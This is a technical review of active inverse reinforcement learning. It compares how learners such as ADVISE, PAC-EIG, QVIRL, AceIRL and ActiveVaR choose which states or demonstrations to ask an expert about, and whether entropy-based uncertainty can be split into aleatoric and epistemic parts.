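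The clearest evidence about the measure without grouping comes from the short paper that Odom and Natarajan published a year earlier. It uses the same weighted sum on single states in WumpusWorld, and the demonstrator chose a random action in two key states. The learner won the following percentages of games:

| Pieces of advice | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with the highest uncertainty | 0 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
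| Random states | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 |

With the demonstrations alone, it won 0.8%. With up to five pieces of advice, random questions did better than the weighted measure, and with one or three pieces the measure did no better than asking nothing. It was far ahead only at ten pieces. Odom and Natarajan do not say how many runs the percentages come from, and random advice did worse with three pieces than with one, so the small differences may be noise, though the large one at ten is more convincing. The measure's slow start also suggests that much of ADVISE's early lead in the later paper came from grouping, although the two sets of experiments differ in other ways.

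The earlier test also used the kind of mistakes that the measure handles well. If the demonstrator picks a new random action at each visit to a state, the recorded actions there are mixed and F is high. The later experiments used systematic mistakes, which leave F low. ADVISE still did well, perhaps because the distorted reward raised G in the affected states, or because those states happened to be grouped with neighbours that prompted a question covering them too. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

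Neither paper isolates the effect of adding F and G, and without a value for w_p it is uncertain whether both terms noticeably influenced the choice of questions. Repeating the trials with F alone, G alone and several weights in between, while keeping the groups fixed, would test this. If the sum helps, an intermediate weight would beat both extremes. With 25 to 256 states per task, these trials would have been a small addition to the experiments.

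### Later work

A search turned up no later papers that reuse or vary w_p. *Closing the loop*, Starling Lab's list of its work on programs that seek advice, ends in 2018, and the follow-ups it includes use other methods.

One of these, *Learning through Advice-Seeking via Transfer*, by Odom, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, describes a program that carries rules over from one subject to another. For example, a rule that students write papers with their advisers becomes a rule that actors make films with the directors they work under. The program then shows an expert the rules that fit its training data most accurately, and the expert refines them. The program therefore chooses its questions by accuracy rather than uncertainty. This is a drawback when the training data contain systematic errors, because a useful rule may fit such data badly.

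*Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018, with Odom and Natarajan among the co-authors) uses a measure close to G but has no counterpart to F, because a planner has no demonstrations to learn from. The program plans by breaking a task into smaller ones, and at each step it chooses between several methods of doing so. It scores each method by adding three numbers: the inverse of the estimated plan length, the inverse of the remaining distance to the goal, and the number of expert preferences for the method minus the number against it. The Boltzmann formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the program queries the expert when their entropy exceeds a threshold.

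Advice acts on the entropy more directly in this planner than in ADVISE. Suppose three methods have equal scores, so the entropy is ln 3 = 1.099. If the expert prefers the first and advises against the second, the first score rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the entropy falls to 0.832. In ADVISE, an answer affects G only after the algorithm has learned a new reward and run value iteration again.

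*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses entropy to decide when to ask for advice. In a block-stacking task, a program that asked for advice earned higher rewards and learned more steadily than one without advice. Unrequested advice could do harm. In the game Kangaroo, the program learned to play almost optimally on its own, but did much worse when it began with the rule "always go up when on a ladder". This rule is right in many situations but wrong in some. The same is true of ADVISE's answers when a group contains states that need different actions.

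*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also combines two kinds of uncertainty, but not the same two as ADVISE. Its learner knows neither the expert's policy nor the transition function, so it must explore the environment to learn about both. It chooses where to explore by combining its uncertainty about what the expert would do with its uncertainty about where actions lead. ADVISE doesn't need the second kind because it assumes that the learner already knows the transition function.

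## Separating missing knowledge from equally good actions

ADVISE computes G from a single learned reward, so G doesn't measure how much that reward disagrees with others that fit the demonstrations equally well. Bayesian IRL instead assigns a probability to every candidate reward. A learner can use these probabilities to distinguish a lack of information about the best action in a state from evidence that several actions are equally good.

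### The reward posterior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior p(r), the probability it gives to each reward r before it has any demonstrations. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward. With a Boltzmann demonstrator, this gives

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) × Π exp(βQ_r(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_r(s, b)),

where D stands for the demonstrations and the product runs over every recorded state and action. Q_r is the Q-value of acting as well as possible under r, and a larger β means a more consistent demonstrator. The learner then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The chance of landing in each next state doesn't depend on the reward, so it cancels.

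Suppose a robot is in a corridor and the goal is at one end, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner gives each end a probability of 0.5 and assumes the demonstrator moves towards the goal nine times in ten. After one recorded RIGHT, the probability that the goal is on the right rises to 0.9. After a second RIGHT, it rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. If the next action is LEFT, the probability falls back to 0.9.

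A learner commonly acts by following the single policy with the highest average return over the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues note that it can find this policy by planning once with the average reward. When the learner chooses a question, it must predict what the expert would do, which requires keeping the possible rewards separate rather than averaging them.

### Splitting the entropy in two

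Each reward r implies a Boltzmann policy p_r. Weighting these policies by the posterior probabilities of their rewards and adding them up gives the averaged policy, which is the learner's prediction of the expert's next action. Its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the averaged policy = average entropy of the policies + mutual information between action and reward.

The average entropy is the randomness that would remain in the expert's choice if the learner knew the reward. The mutual information is the average reduction in the entropy of the reward posterior from seeing one expert action in that state. It is zero when every reward implies the same action probabilities, because no action would then be evidence for one reward over another.

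Here are four cases with two equally likely rewards and two actions, LEFT and RIGHT:

| Case | Probability of RIGHT under each reward | Entropy of averaged policy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Opposite actions, no mistakes | 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Opposite actions, some mistakes | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
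| Same best action, different gaps | 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.533 | 0.436 | 0.097 |

The averaged policy is half LEFT and half RIGHT in the known tie. It is the same when opposite actions are optimal under the two rewards and the expert makes no mistakes. In the known tie, asking the expert gives no information about the reward, because each answer has the same probability under both rewards. In the other case, one answer identifies the reward, so the entropy of the posterior falls from ln 2 to zero, which matches the mutual information of 0.693.

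The expert's mistakes make each answer less informative. With opposite actions and a 10% chance of a mistake, one answer provides 0.368 nats, a little over half of the information the learner is missing.

In the last case, RIGHT is the best action under both rewards, which differ only in how much better it is. An answer would give the learner information about the reward but wouldn't change its policy. Mutual information with the reward is therefore an imperfect criterion for a learner whose only goal is to act well.

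### What F and G measure in these terms

F mixes missing data with the demonstrator's own randomness. The add-one smoothing in F makes it possible to calculate how much of each there is. Suppose the learner treats every state separately and starts by considering all possible sets of action probabilities equally likely. Its averaged prediction after N recorded actions is then exactly (n_a + 1)/(N + 4), the smoothed frequency. F is the entropy of that prediction, so it splits in the same way:

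| Recorded actions | F | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (state A) | 1.386 | 1.083 | 0.303 |
| RIGHT three times | 1.154 | 0.974 | 0.180 |
| RIGHT seven times, each other direction once | 1.154 | 1.056 | 0.098 |
| RIGHT five times, DOWN five times (state C) | 1.103 | 1.009 | 0.095 |
| RIGHT ten times (state B) | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

F is 1.154 both after three consistent recordings and after ten mixed ones, but the mutual information is nearly twice as high after the three consistent ones. F is much higher in state C than in state B, yet another recording would teach the learner about equally little in either state. State D, with ten mistaken DOWNs, has the same values as B.

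The mutual information in this table concerns the demonstrator's habits in one state. It differs from the mutual information with the reward, which also depends on what the learner has inferred from other cells.

G is the entropy of a single policy, so it resembles one of the terms in the average entropy. (Odom and Natarajan also fix the constant in the Boltzmann formula at 1, whereas a Bayesian learner uses the demonstrator's β.) G is 0.693 in the known tie. When the two rewards favor opposite actions and the demonstrator makes no mistakes, the corresponding entropy is zero whichever reward the learner has settled on. A learner that chose its questions by G would therefore ask about the tie and skip the disagreement. No value of w_p can fix this, because neither F nor G compares rewards. F helps only indirectly, because rewards often disagree where there are few recordings.

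In the 5 by 5 grid with the possible charge on the bottom row, a learner that settled on the charge had a G of only 0.08 three steps to the left of the goal. If the learner instead keeps a posterior with equal probability on both rewards and β is 1, the mutual information in that cell is 0.48. One action from the expert would then remove, on average, about two thirds of the doubt about the charge.

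### Lopes, Melo and Montesano's criterion

Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced active learning to IRL in 2009 and already used the reward posterior to choose questions. They also named two sources of uncertainty, but their pair differs from Odom and Natarajan's. One is that many rewards can lead to the same policy, and the other is that the demonstrations may not specify the policy in some states.

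The criterion measures how much the probability of each action varies across the posterior. For every action in a state, the learner computes its probability under each candidate reward, sorts these probabilities into bins and computes the entropy of the distribution over bins. It averages this entropy over the actions and asks about the state with the highest average. In the known tie, the probability of RIGHT is 0.5 under every reward, so all the weight falls into one bin and the score is zero. If opposite actions are optimal under different rewards, the weight is split evenly between the top and bottom bins, and the score is 0.693.

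*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises this criterion for returning to states where several actions are equally good. The definition does not imply this behaviour, since a tie the learner already knows about scores zero.

A better objection is that the criterion can reward differences that don't matter. Bajgar and colleagues construct an example with two states and a β of 2. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the learner already knows which is best. In the second, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better. The criterion still scores the first state higher, at 0.693 nats compared with 0.596 for the second (1 and 0.860 in bits, the unit they use).

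However, this result depends on treating almost identical probabilities as different. In the state with the known best action, the expert chooses it with probability 0.9997 under one reward and 0.99999 under the other. With ten bins, the number Bajgar and colleagues use for this criterion in their experiments, both values fall into the same bin, so the state's score drops to zero and the learner queries the right state. Mutual information needs no bins and gives about 0.0001 for the state with the known best action and 0.059 for the other.

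Lopes and colleagues' results depended on how the reward was represented. Their active learner needed about a third as many samples as random questioning when the reward was parameterised, meaning it had only a few unknown numbers. Active questioning brought no clear gain with a general reward, which has a separate unknown for every state. This is plausible because an answer in one state can settle the policy in many others when the reward is parameterised. With a general reward, the learner has to gather information in nearly every state, so the order of the questions matters less.

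### Summing entropy along a route, and the jail

Asking for one action at a time is awkward in tasks such as driving, where it is easier for a person to drive for a while than to label hundreds of separate moments. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, therefore choose only where a demonstration should start. As Bajgar and colleagues describe the method, it scores a starting state s₀ by

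expected sum, over the states on the route from s₀, of the entropy of the averaged policy,

where the averaged policy also generates the imagined routes. The score uses the whole entropy, so a known tie counts as much as a real disagreement.

Two later papers tested this criterion on the grid with the jail cell, where the learner has to find the values of mud, water and lava. The grid is 6 by 6, with a goal worth 100 and ordinary cells worth −1. The robot has five actions, including staying in place. All five have the same effect in jail, so each step there has the maximum entropy, ln 5 = 1.609. Routes end only at the goal, which a robot in jail never reaches, so *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had to cut such routes off after 15 steps. The jail still scores about 24, and no other starting cell can score higher. The learner therefore requested a demonstration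 from the jail every time, though no demonstration there could reveal anything about mud, water or lava.

The paper proposes to use the expected information gain instead, which is the mutual information between the reward and the whole demonstrated route. To estimate it for one starting state, the learner

1. draws a number of rewards from the posterior (20 in the experiments);
2. simulates the expert's route under each reward (twice per reward);
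3. compares the logarithm of the route's probability under the reward that produced it with the logarithm of its average probability under all the sampled rewards;
4. averages the differences.

In jail, every route has the same probability under every reward, so all the differences are zero and the learner looks elsewhere.

The researchers ran the jail grid with 10 random sets of terrain values and a 7 by 7 grid with 16 random sets of rewards, one reward per cell. On both grids, the information-gain criterion left less uncertainty about the reward and produced better policies than random questions or Kweon and colleagues' criterion. On the grid without a jail, Kweon and colleagues' criterion did better than random questions at first and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that high entropy identifies useful questions early on, but that much of the entropy remaining later comes from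 the expert's own randomness.

They also compared whole routes with single actions. The learner learned more from one route than from one action. But it learned still more when it could ask about as many separate states as the route had steps, because it could choose each state. The better kind of question therefore depends on how much of the expert's time each one takes.

Researchers with a rival method designed the jail grid as a counterexample, so it does not show how often Kweon and colleagues' criterion would fail in practice. But ties also caused problems on an 8 by 8 grid with random rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that the criterion brought little improvement there after about 50 questions because it kept returning to states with several similarly good actions.

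### Asking only what the policy needs

Bajgar and colleagues use one criterion for learning the reward and another for acting well. Reward-EIG is the expected information gain (EIG) about the reward, and PAC-EIG is the EIG about whether the learned policy chooses well. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible.

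PAC-EIG compares the action the policy would take in each state with every alternative. A comparison has one of three labels:

- correct, if the alternative is no better;
- approximately correct, if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε;
- not correct, if it is better by (1 − γ)ε or more.

The factor 1 − γ accounts for small losses adding up over time, since a loss of (1 − γ)ε at every step gives a discounted total of ε. Each reward in the posterior implies its own set of labels, and the learner requests the demonstration it expects to be most informative about which labels are right. While it is still requesting demonstrations, it uses the policy that picks the action most likely to be best in each state.

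Seeking information about the policy's total loss is simpler but can fail. Suppose the learner knows that one action is worth 0 and that the other two are worth 50 and −100, but not which of those two is which. It chooses the action worth 0, because each of the others is worth −25 on average. Its loss compared with the best action is then certain to be 50, so it has nothing left to learn about the size of the loss, even though it still doesn't know which action is best. The separate labels for each alternative avoid this problem because they differ depending on which action is worth 50.

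Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG can't get stuck. As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, at least one state offers an information gain of at least

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The total uncertainty about the labels is finite, so dividing it by this minimum gives an upper limit on the expected number of questions.

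The limit is far too loose to use for planning. For the 10 by 10 grid in the experiments, with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 9 trillion questions, while the learner needed about 50. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight. It is useful because it rules out the kind of permanent trap that the jail represents.

The tests used 16 random instances of each of three grids. On the jail grid, both criteria led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in every instance. The 10 by 10 grid had only two possible starting cells, so large parts of it were irrelevant to the robot. The best criterion there was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how much discounted time the policy spends in it. By the 50th question, the learned policy had no measurable loss. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG, so the gain came from the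 weighting.

On the 8 by 8 grid, where the robot could start anywhere, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG performed similarly. Both beat the criteria of Lopes and colleagues and Kweon and colleagues, but an older criterion based on lost reward roughly matched them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from considering disagreement within the posterior, and less from exactly how it is measured.

### What a posterior costs

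For all but the simplest problems, no formula gives the posterior directly. Ramachandran and Amir's original method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. At every step, it has to solve the MDP again to calculate how probable the recorded actions are under the new reward. This is quick on a small grid, but Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in tasks that need a deep neural network, a single solution can take hours and the method would need thousands of them.

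Each answer changes the posterior, so it has to be estimated again after every question. In their grid experiments, Bajgar and colleagues restarted the sampling after each answer, which took about 5 seconds on the jail grid and about 5 minutes on the 10 by 10 grid, using one processor thread. At that rate, a run of 150 questions on the larger grid takes around twelve hours. Evaluating the criteria for choosing questions added almost no time. Odom and Natarajan's learner, by comparison, solves one linear program and runs value iteration once per question.

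Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, another outputs a single set of Q-values, and a penalty keeps the rewards and Q-values consistent. AVRIL trains only once, so they estimate that it is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need. But a single set of Q-values gives a single policy, so AVRIL represents uncertainty about the reward but not about the policy. The mutual information calculated from its policy would therefore be zero in every state.

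To keep both kinds of uncertainty, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Q-values. Finding Q-values from a reward requires planning, but going the other way takes only one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

For example, in the bottom-row cell two steps from the goal, RIGHT has a Q-value of 9 and the best Q-value in the next cell is 10, so the reward for the move is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An earlier MCMC method, ValueWalk, already used this shortcut, and the new method, QVIRL, combines it with variational inference. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every Q-value and a correlation for every pair. The correlations are necessary because the expert's actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. The data may therefore determine those differences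 well but leave the overall level largely uncertain.

Training adjusts the network so that the recorded actions become probable while the implied rewards stay close to the prior. The maximum in the equation complicates this, because the larger of two normally distributed quantities is not normally distributed. QVIRL approximates the maximum with a normal distribution, using a standard method that takes the actions two at a time. It also approximates the probability of each action, which has no exact formula when the Q-values are uncertain.

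The researchers compared QVIRL with ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps. A 90% interval should contain the true reward in 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals did so in 90.1%, ValueWalk's in 88.8% and AVRIL's in 52.1%. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, the learned policies scored 70.8 with QVIRL, 75.4 with ValueWalk and −22.2 with AVRIL. QVIRL lagged further behind ValueWalk when the aim was to do well in the worst tenth of cases (49.7 against 62.1), which suggests that it approximates the extremes of the posterior less accurately.

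With Reward-EIG choosing up to 30 starting states, QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk on these grids, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, which has continuous states, QVIRL did much better over 10 runs with either Reward-EIG or the criterion based on lost reward than with random questions. Lunar Lander is a simulated game, and the expert was a trained program, but it is a much larger problem than the grids used in the other tests of these criteria.

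### Whether the two parts are aleatoric and epistemic

Many researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain with full knowledge, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022) defines these terms for ordinary reinforcement learning, where aleatoric uncertainty is the irreducible randomness of the environment. In active IRL, the randomness is in the expert's choice of action. That choice may not be truly random, since an expert choosing between equally good actions may have a habit that the model leaves out.

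Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that average entropy and mutual information do not behave as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should, and they doubt that total uncertainty can be split into a sum of the two. One of their objections is that mutual information is not highest when the learner knows nothing. If a state has two actions and the learner considers every probability of RIGHT from 0 to 1 equally likely, the entropy of the averaged policy is 0.693, of which 0.5 is average entropy and 0.193 is mutual information. A learner that has narrowed the probability to either 0 or 1, both equally likely, knows more, yet its mutual information is higher, at 0.693.

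This is a good reason not to use mutual information as a measure of ignorance. It is less of a problem for choosing questions, because mutual information correctly measures how much the learner can expect to learn from the next answer. One answer settles the probability of RIGHT if it must be 0 or 1, but settles little if it could be any value from 0 to 1. A learner that looks only one question ahead may still neglect a state where learning something important takes several answers.

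A related objection is that the supposedly irreducible part shrinks with more data. If the learner that knew nothing sees ten RIGHTs in a row, its average entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.252, even though the expert's randomness hasn't changed. This happens because the average entropy is only the learner's current estimate of that randomness, and it includes many action probabilities that later turn out to be wrong. The estimate should approach the true value as recordings accumulate, if the model of the expert is right. With few recordings, the split between the two parts is uncertain.

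The split also depends on β, which these methods usually assume to be known. With a larger β, the actions predicted by different rewards differ more clearly, so more of the entropy counts as mutual information. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL with different values of β and found that, with few demonstrations, it did better when it assumed a less consistent expert than the real one. The learner can also mistake a habit for a preference. If RIGHT and DOWN are equally good but the expert always goes RIGHT, the Boltzmann model gives ten RIGHTs in a row a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. Unless the learner's features force a tie, the posterior then moves towards rewards that make RIGHT better.

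Charpentier and colleagues propose that epistemic uncertainty should fall as a program trains in one environment and be higher in environments very unlike it. They note that some common approximations, such as training several networks and comparing their predictions, are not guaranteed to have either property. Even an exact posterior can fail when the model behind it is wrong. If the learner has mistaken lava for mud, for instance, all its candidate rewards may imply the same way of crossing it.

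The learner misses the consistent mistake in state D for the same reason. The ten DOWNs have moved the posterior towards rewards that make DOWN the best action, so the learner predicts that the expert would answer DOWN again, and the mutual information is low. The answer RIGHT would change the posterior considerably, but the learner assigns it so little probability that it doesn't ask.

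## Alternatives to a chosen weight: separate thresholds, error bounds and lost reward

A learner needs the weight w_p only because it adds two measures of uncertainty that have no common unit. It can avoid choosing a weight by testing each uncertainty against its own threshold, by deriving how much each one adds to the error in the reward, or by estimating how much reward its policy might lose.

### One threshold for each kind of doubt

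Separate tests are older than Odom and Natarajan's sum. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built a learner that practises a task and decides at each step whether to act or to stop and request a demonstration. It infers no reward. As in behaviour cloning, it trains a classifier that predicts the teacher's action from the state, and the classifier also gives a confidence for each prediction. The learner acts alone only if the state passes two tests:

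- The nearest demonstrated state is closer than a distance threshold, which Chernova and Veloso set at three times the average distance between a demonstrated state and its nearest neighbour.
- The classifier's confidence is above a second threshold, which the learner calculates from the classifier's errors.

The learner sets the second threshold by testing the classifier on held-out demonstrations and averaging the confidence of its wrong predictions. It calculates a separate value for each of the classifier's decision boundaries, because a single value tends to be too strict in some regions and too lax in others.

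Confidence alone would not be enough, because a classifier can have high confidence where it has no data. For example, if the demonstrated states form a ring, many classifiers have their highest confidence in the empty middle.

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing demonstrations in a driving simulator. The car travels at 60 mph through slower traffic and can stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. The totals include the 300 demonstrated steps that every method started with.

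| Who chooses the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in collision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, by anticipating what the learner needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, with one confidence threshold picked by hand | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, with several calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner with calculated thresholds, plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

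Calculating the thresholds halved the number of demonstrations. The remaining collisions typically happened when the car merged too close to another car, a mistake the learner made confidently enough to pass both tests. Corrections eliminated these collisions. Using corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the full method, but the car collided 278 times during training, compared with 188 times under the full method. One of the two researchers was the only teacher, so the results may not hold for other people.

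### Either test, or a sum

The two tests only loosely resemble F and G. F combines scarcity, which distance measures, with disagreement between the actions recorded in similar states, which lowers the classifier's confidence. The main cause of a high G is a tie between Q-values, which cannot arise in this learner because it has no Q-values. In state B, where the demonstrator always went RIGHT, the learner would go RIGHT without asking. It would ask in state C, where the recordings are mixed.

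Whether the learner asked in state A, which has no recordings, would depend on the neighbouring cells. If the learner counts each visited cell once, neighbouring cells on a route are 1 apart and the distance threshold is 3. An unvisited cell beside the route then counts as familiar, even if it contains lava.

A learner could also apply separate thresholds to F and G, for example by asking a question whenever F is above 1.2 or G is above 0.85. A would then trigger a question through F (1.386) and B through G (0.884), but C would not, because its values of 1.103 and 0.838 are both just under the thresholds. With equal weights, C has the highest sum, and a threshold of 0.9 on that sum would select A and C but not B. A sum can trigger a question when both values are moderately high, even if neither exceeds its own threshold. It can also miss a high value on one measure when the other is low,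 whereas separate thresholds would catch it.

Lowering the thresholds to 1.0 and 0.8 would select A, B and C. No pair of thresholds selects D, the state with the consistent mistake, without also selecting the other three, because D has the same F as B and the same G as A.

Unlike the sum, separate thresholds show which test a state failed, so the learner can request more demonstrations where data are scarce and ask a more specific question where the policy is undecided. But a fixed threshold on G depends on the units of the reward, just as the weight does. Dividing the Q-values by three puts G above 0.85 in all four states, and tripling them puts it below 0.85 in all four.

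Chernova and Veloso calculate the threshold from errors, which reduces this problem because the threshold moves with the scores. However, the held-back demonstrations contain the same consistent mistakes as the rest, so the learner counts a wrong prediction in D as correct.

Equally good actions cause a different failure. A driver with an obstacle straight ahead and free space on both sides may swerve left one time and right the next. More demonstrations don't resolve the mix, so the learner keeps requesting them. Chernova and Veloso developed an extension in 2008 that finds regions where several actions are equally good and represents the choice explicitly in the policy.

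Thresholds also don't rank states, so a learner allowed ten questions might use them all on the first ten doubtful states it enters. They do suit a robot that must decide whether to act now, and Gammelli and colleagues still described a confidence threshold for that purpose in 2026.

### Adding errors that have the same unit

AceIRL, the algorithm in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds two uncertainties but needs no hand-picked weight, because it first converts both into errors in the reward. Its learner has to estimate the expert's policy π and the transition function P. Leaving out the step numbers, the bound is

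|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ A(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π̂(a | s)| + Σ V(s′) × |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|,

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and hats mark the learner's estimates. For every reward r that fits the true expert and environment, some reward r̂ that fits the estimates is at least this close. A(s, a) is the penalty on an action that the expert avoids, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. A mistake about the expert therefore matters more when the penalty is large, and a mistake about the environment matters more when the states involved are valuable.

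The relative size of the two terms is derived, not chosen. The learner doesn't know A or V, so it replaces both with the largest value they could have, (H − h)R_max, where H is the length of the task, h is the current step and R_max is the largest possible reward. A standard statistical inequality then limits the error of each estimate after n visits:

- policy term ≤ (H − h)R_max × √(ℓ/n)
- environment term ≤ (H − h)R_max × √(2ℓ/n)

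Here ℓ is a logarithm that grows slowly with n and the size of the task. The limit on the environment term is always √2 (about 1.41) times the limit on the policy term. A different R_max would scale both limits by the same factor, so it could not change the order in which the learner explores, whereas r_max can change that order when the weighted sum is used.

The disadvantage is that both limits depend on the same visit count, so their ratio is the same in every state. At any given step, the total depends only on how often the learner has visited that state, and mixed recordings add no more to it than consistent ones. The total is also very conservative. In a task with 25 states, four actions and ten steps, and with a 10% chance of error allowed, it stays at its maximum until the learner has visited the same state and action at the same step about 180 times.

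The policy term also depends on an assumption about the expert. The proof treats "the expert never takes this action" as equal to one minus the action's probability. This is exact if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, as the simulated experts did. It fails if, for example, RIGHT and DOWN are equally good and the expert goes RIGHT nine times in ten and DOWN otherwise. Until the learner sees the expert go DOWN, its reward may include the full penalty for that action, but the bound allows for only a tenth of it.

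AceIRL's second source of uncertainty is where actions lead, not the ambiguity that G measures. On Odom and Natarajan's grid, the learner knows the transition function, so the environment term would be zero, and no other term would reflect a tied policy. The learner would favor observing the expert in A, but it would have no basis for choosing among B, C and D, which have ten recordings each.

AceIRL Greedy, the simpler version of the algorithm, adds up the possible error along future routes and explores where the total is highest. It stops when four times the total from the starting state is below a chosen limit. The full version also predicts how much the next round of exploration will reduce the error and considers only policies that could still be optimal.

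These additions made a large difference in a test with four paths, only one of which led to a reward. With 50 episodes of exploration between updates, the full version needed 10,780 samples on average to bring the policy's loss below 0.4, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Random exploration needed 17,840 and AceIRL Greedy needed 24,180. A derived balance between the two uncertainties was therefore not enough to beat random exploration in this task. The learner also had to ignore errors that couldn't affect its final policy. On three smaller tasks from earlier work, the differences between the three methods were mostly small.

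*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent bound that also has two terms, but asking questions can reduce only one of them. The learner chooses which of several transition functions the expert should demonstrate under. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and choosing actively helps reduce it. The second depends on which transition functions are available. For example, no number of demonstrations on the slippery grid will show what the robot should do once it stops slipping. A learner that combined the two terms into one score might keep asking questions to reduce an error that only a different environment could remove.

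Active choice is most useful when many of the available environments are redundant. If only one is informative, the paper's guarantee for trying them in turn gets worse as the number of environments grows, while its guarantee for active choice doesn't depend on that number.

### Asking where the policy might lose most

Brown, Cui and Niekum start from the consequences of being wrong. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has a reward posterior and follows the best policy for the most probable reward. For any other plausible reward R, the loss from starting in state s is

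loss(s, R) = (value of the best policy for R) − (value of the learned policy under R).

Each reward gives a different loss, so the learner needs a way to summarise them. It uses value at risk, a measure from finance. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. If the learner draws 1,000 rewards from the posterior and sorts the losses from smallest to largest, the value at risk at level 0.95 is the 950th. The method, called ActiveVaR, works as follows:

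1. Sample rewards from the posterior and find the policy for the most probable one.
2. Calculate the value at risk of that policy from every candidate state.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in the state where it is highest, and update the posterior.
4. Stop when the highest value at risk falls below a chosen limit.

The grid with a possible charge of 5 for entering the bottom row shows how value at risk differs from measuring disagreement. Suppose the rewards with and without the charge are equally likely, and the robot is in the bottom row, three steps to the left of the goal. If the learner's policy assumes no charge, the robot goes RIGHT all the way. If the charge exists, this route is worth −1.40 and the best route is worth 6.56, so the possible loss is 7.96. If the policy assumes the charge, the robot makes a detour and loses only 1.54 if there is no charge. The mutual information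 is the same for both policies because it doesn't depend on the learner's policy, but value at risk makes the question more urgent when the policy assumes no charge.

Harmless ties also add nothing to the value at risk. If RIGHT and DOWN are worth the same in state B under every plausible reward, neither choice can lose anything. If instead RIGHT is better by 2 under half of the plausible rewards and DOWN is better by 2 under the other half, the average Q-values are still tied, and a G calculated from them would be the same as before. But whichever action the policy chooses, the loss is 2 with probability 0.5, so the value at risk at level 0.95 is 2 and the state is worth asking about.

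### A question that entropy repeats

Brown and colleagues use a small grid to show how ActiveVaR differs from Lopes, Melo and Montesano's criterion, which they describe as action entropy. The cells are white, yellow, green or blue, and the reward for each colour is unknown. After one demonstration from a white cell into a green one, both methods first query the white cell in the bottom right corner. The entropy method then picks another cell next to a blue one, while ActiveVaR picks a cell next to a yellow one.

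The second question about blue is useless because the robot cannot avoid blue from any of the rightmost cells. When every route crosses blue, its penalty lowers the value of the best policy and the learned policy equally, so the loss doesn't change. The expert's action probabilities may still be uncertain in those cells, which is enough for the entropy method to select them.

On random 8 by 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the average loss faster than the entropy method or random questions did. The researchers also tested questions in which the robot performs eight steps and a person marks the good and bad parts. ARC, an earlier method based on information gain, learned more from each of these questions than ActiveVaR did, but took an average of 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

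ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random questions in this test. Brown and colleagues suspected that the dense features and rewards made nearly every question informative. In a further test on a grid with sparse features, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss from any starting cell below 0.01.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. For driving, the researchers themselves controlled a car in a three-lane simulator and then examined which situations ActiveVaR would query. As they provided more demonstrations, the queries increasingly targeted rare situations that the earlier driving had not covered. This is sensible, but the experiment had no known reward and did not compare ActiveVaR with another method.

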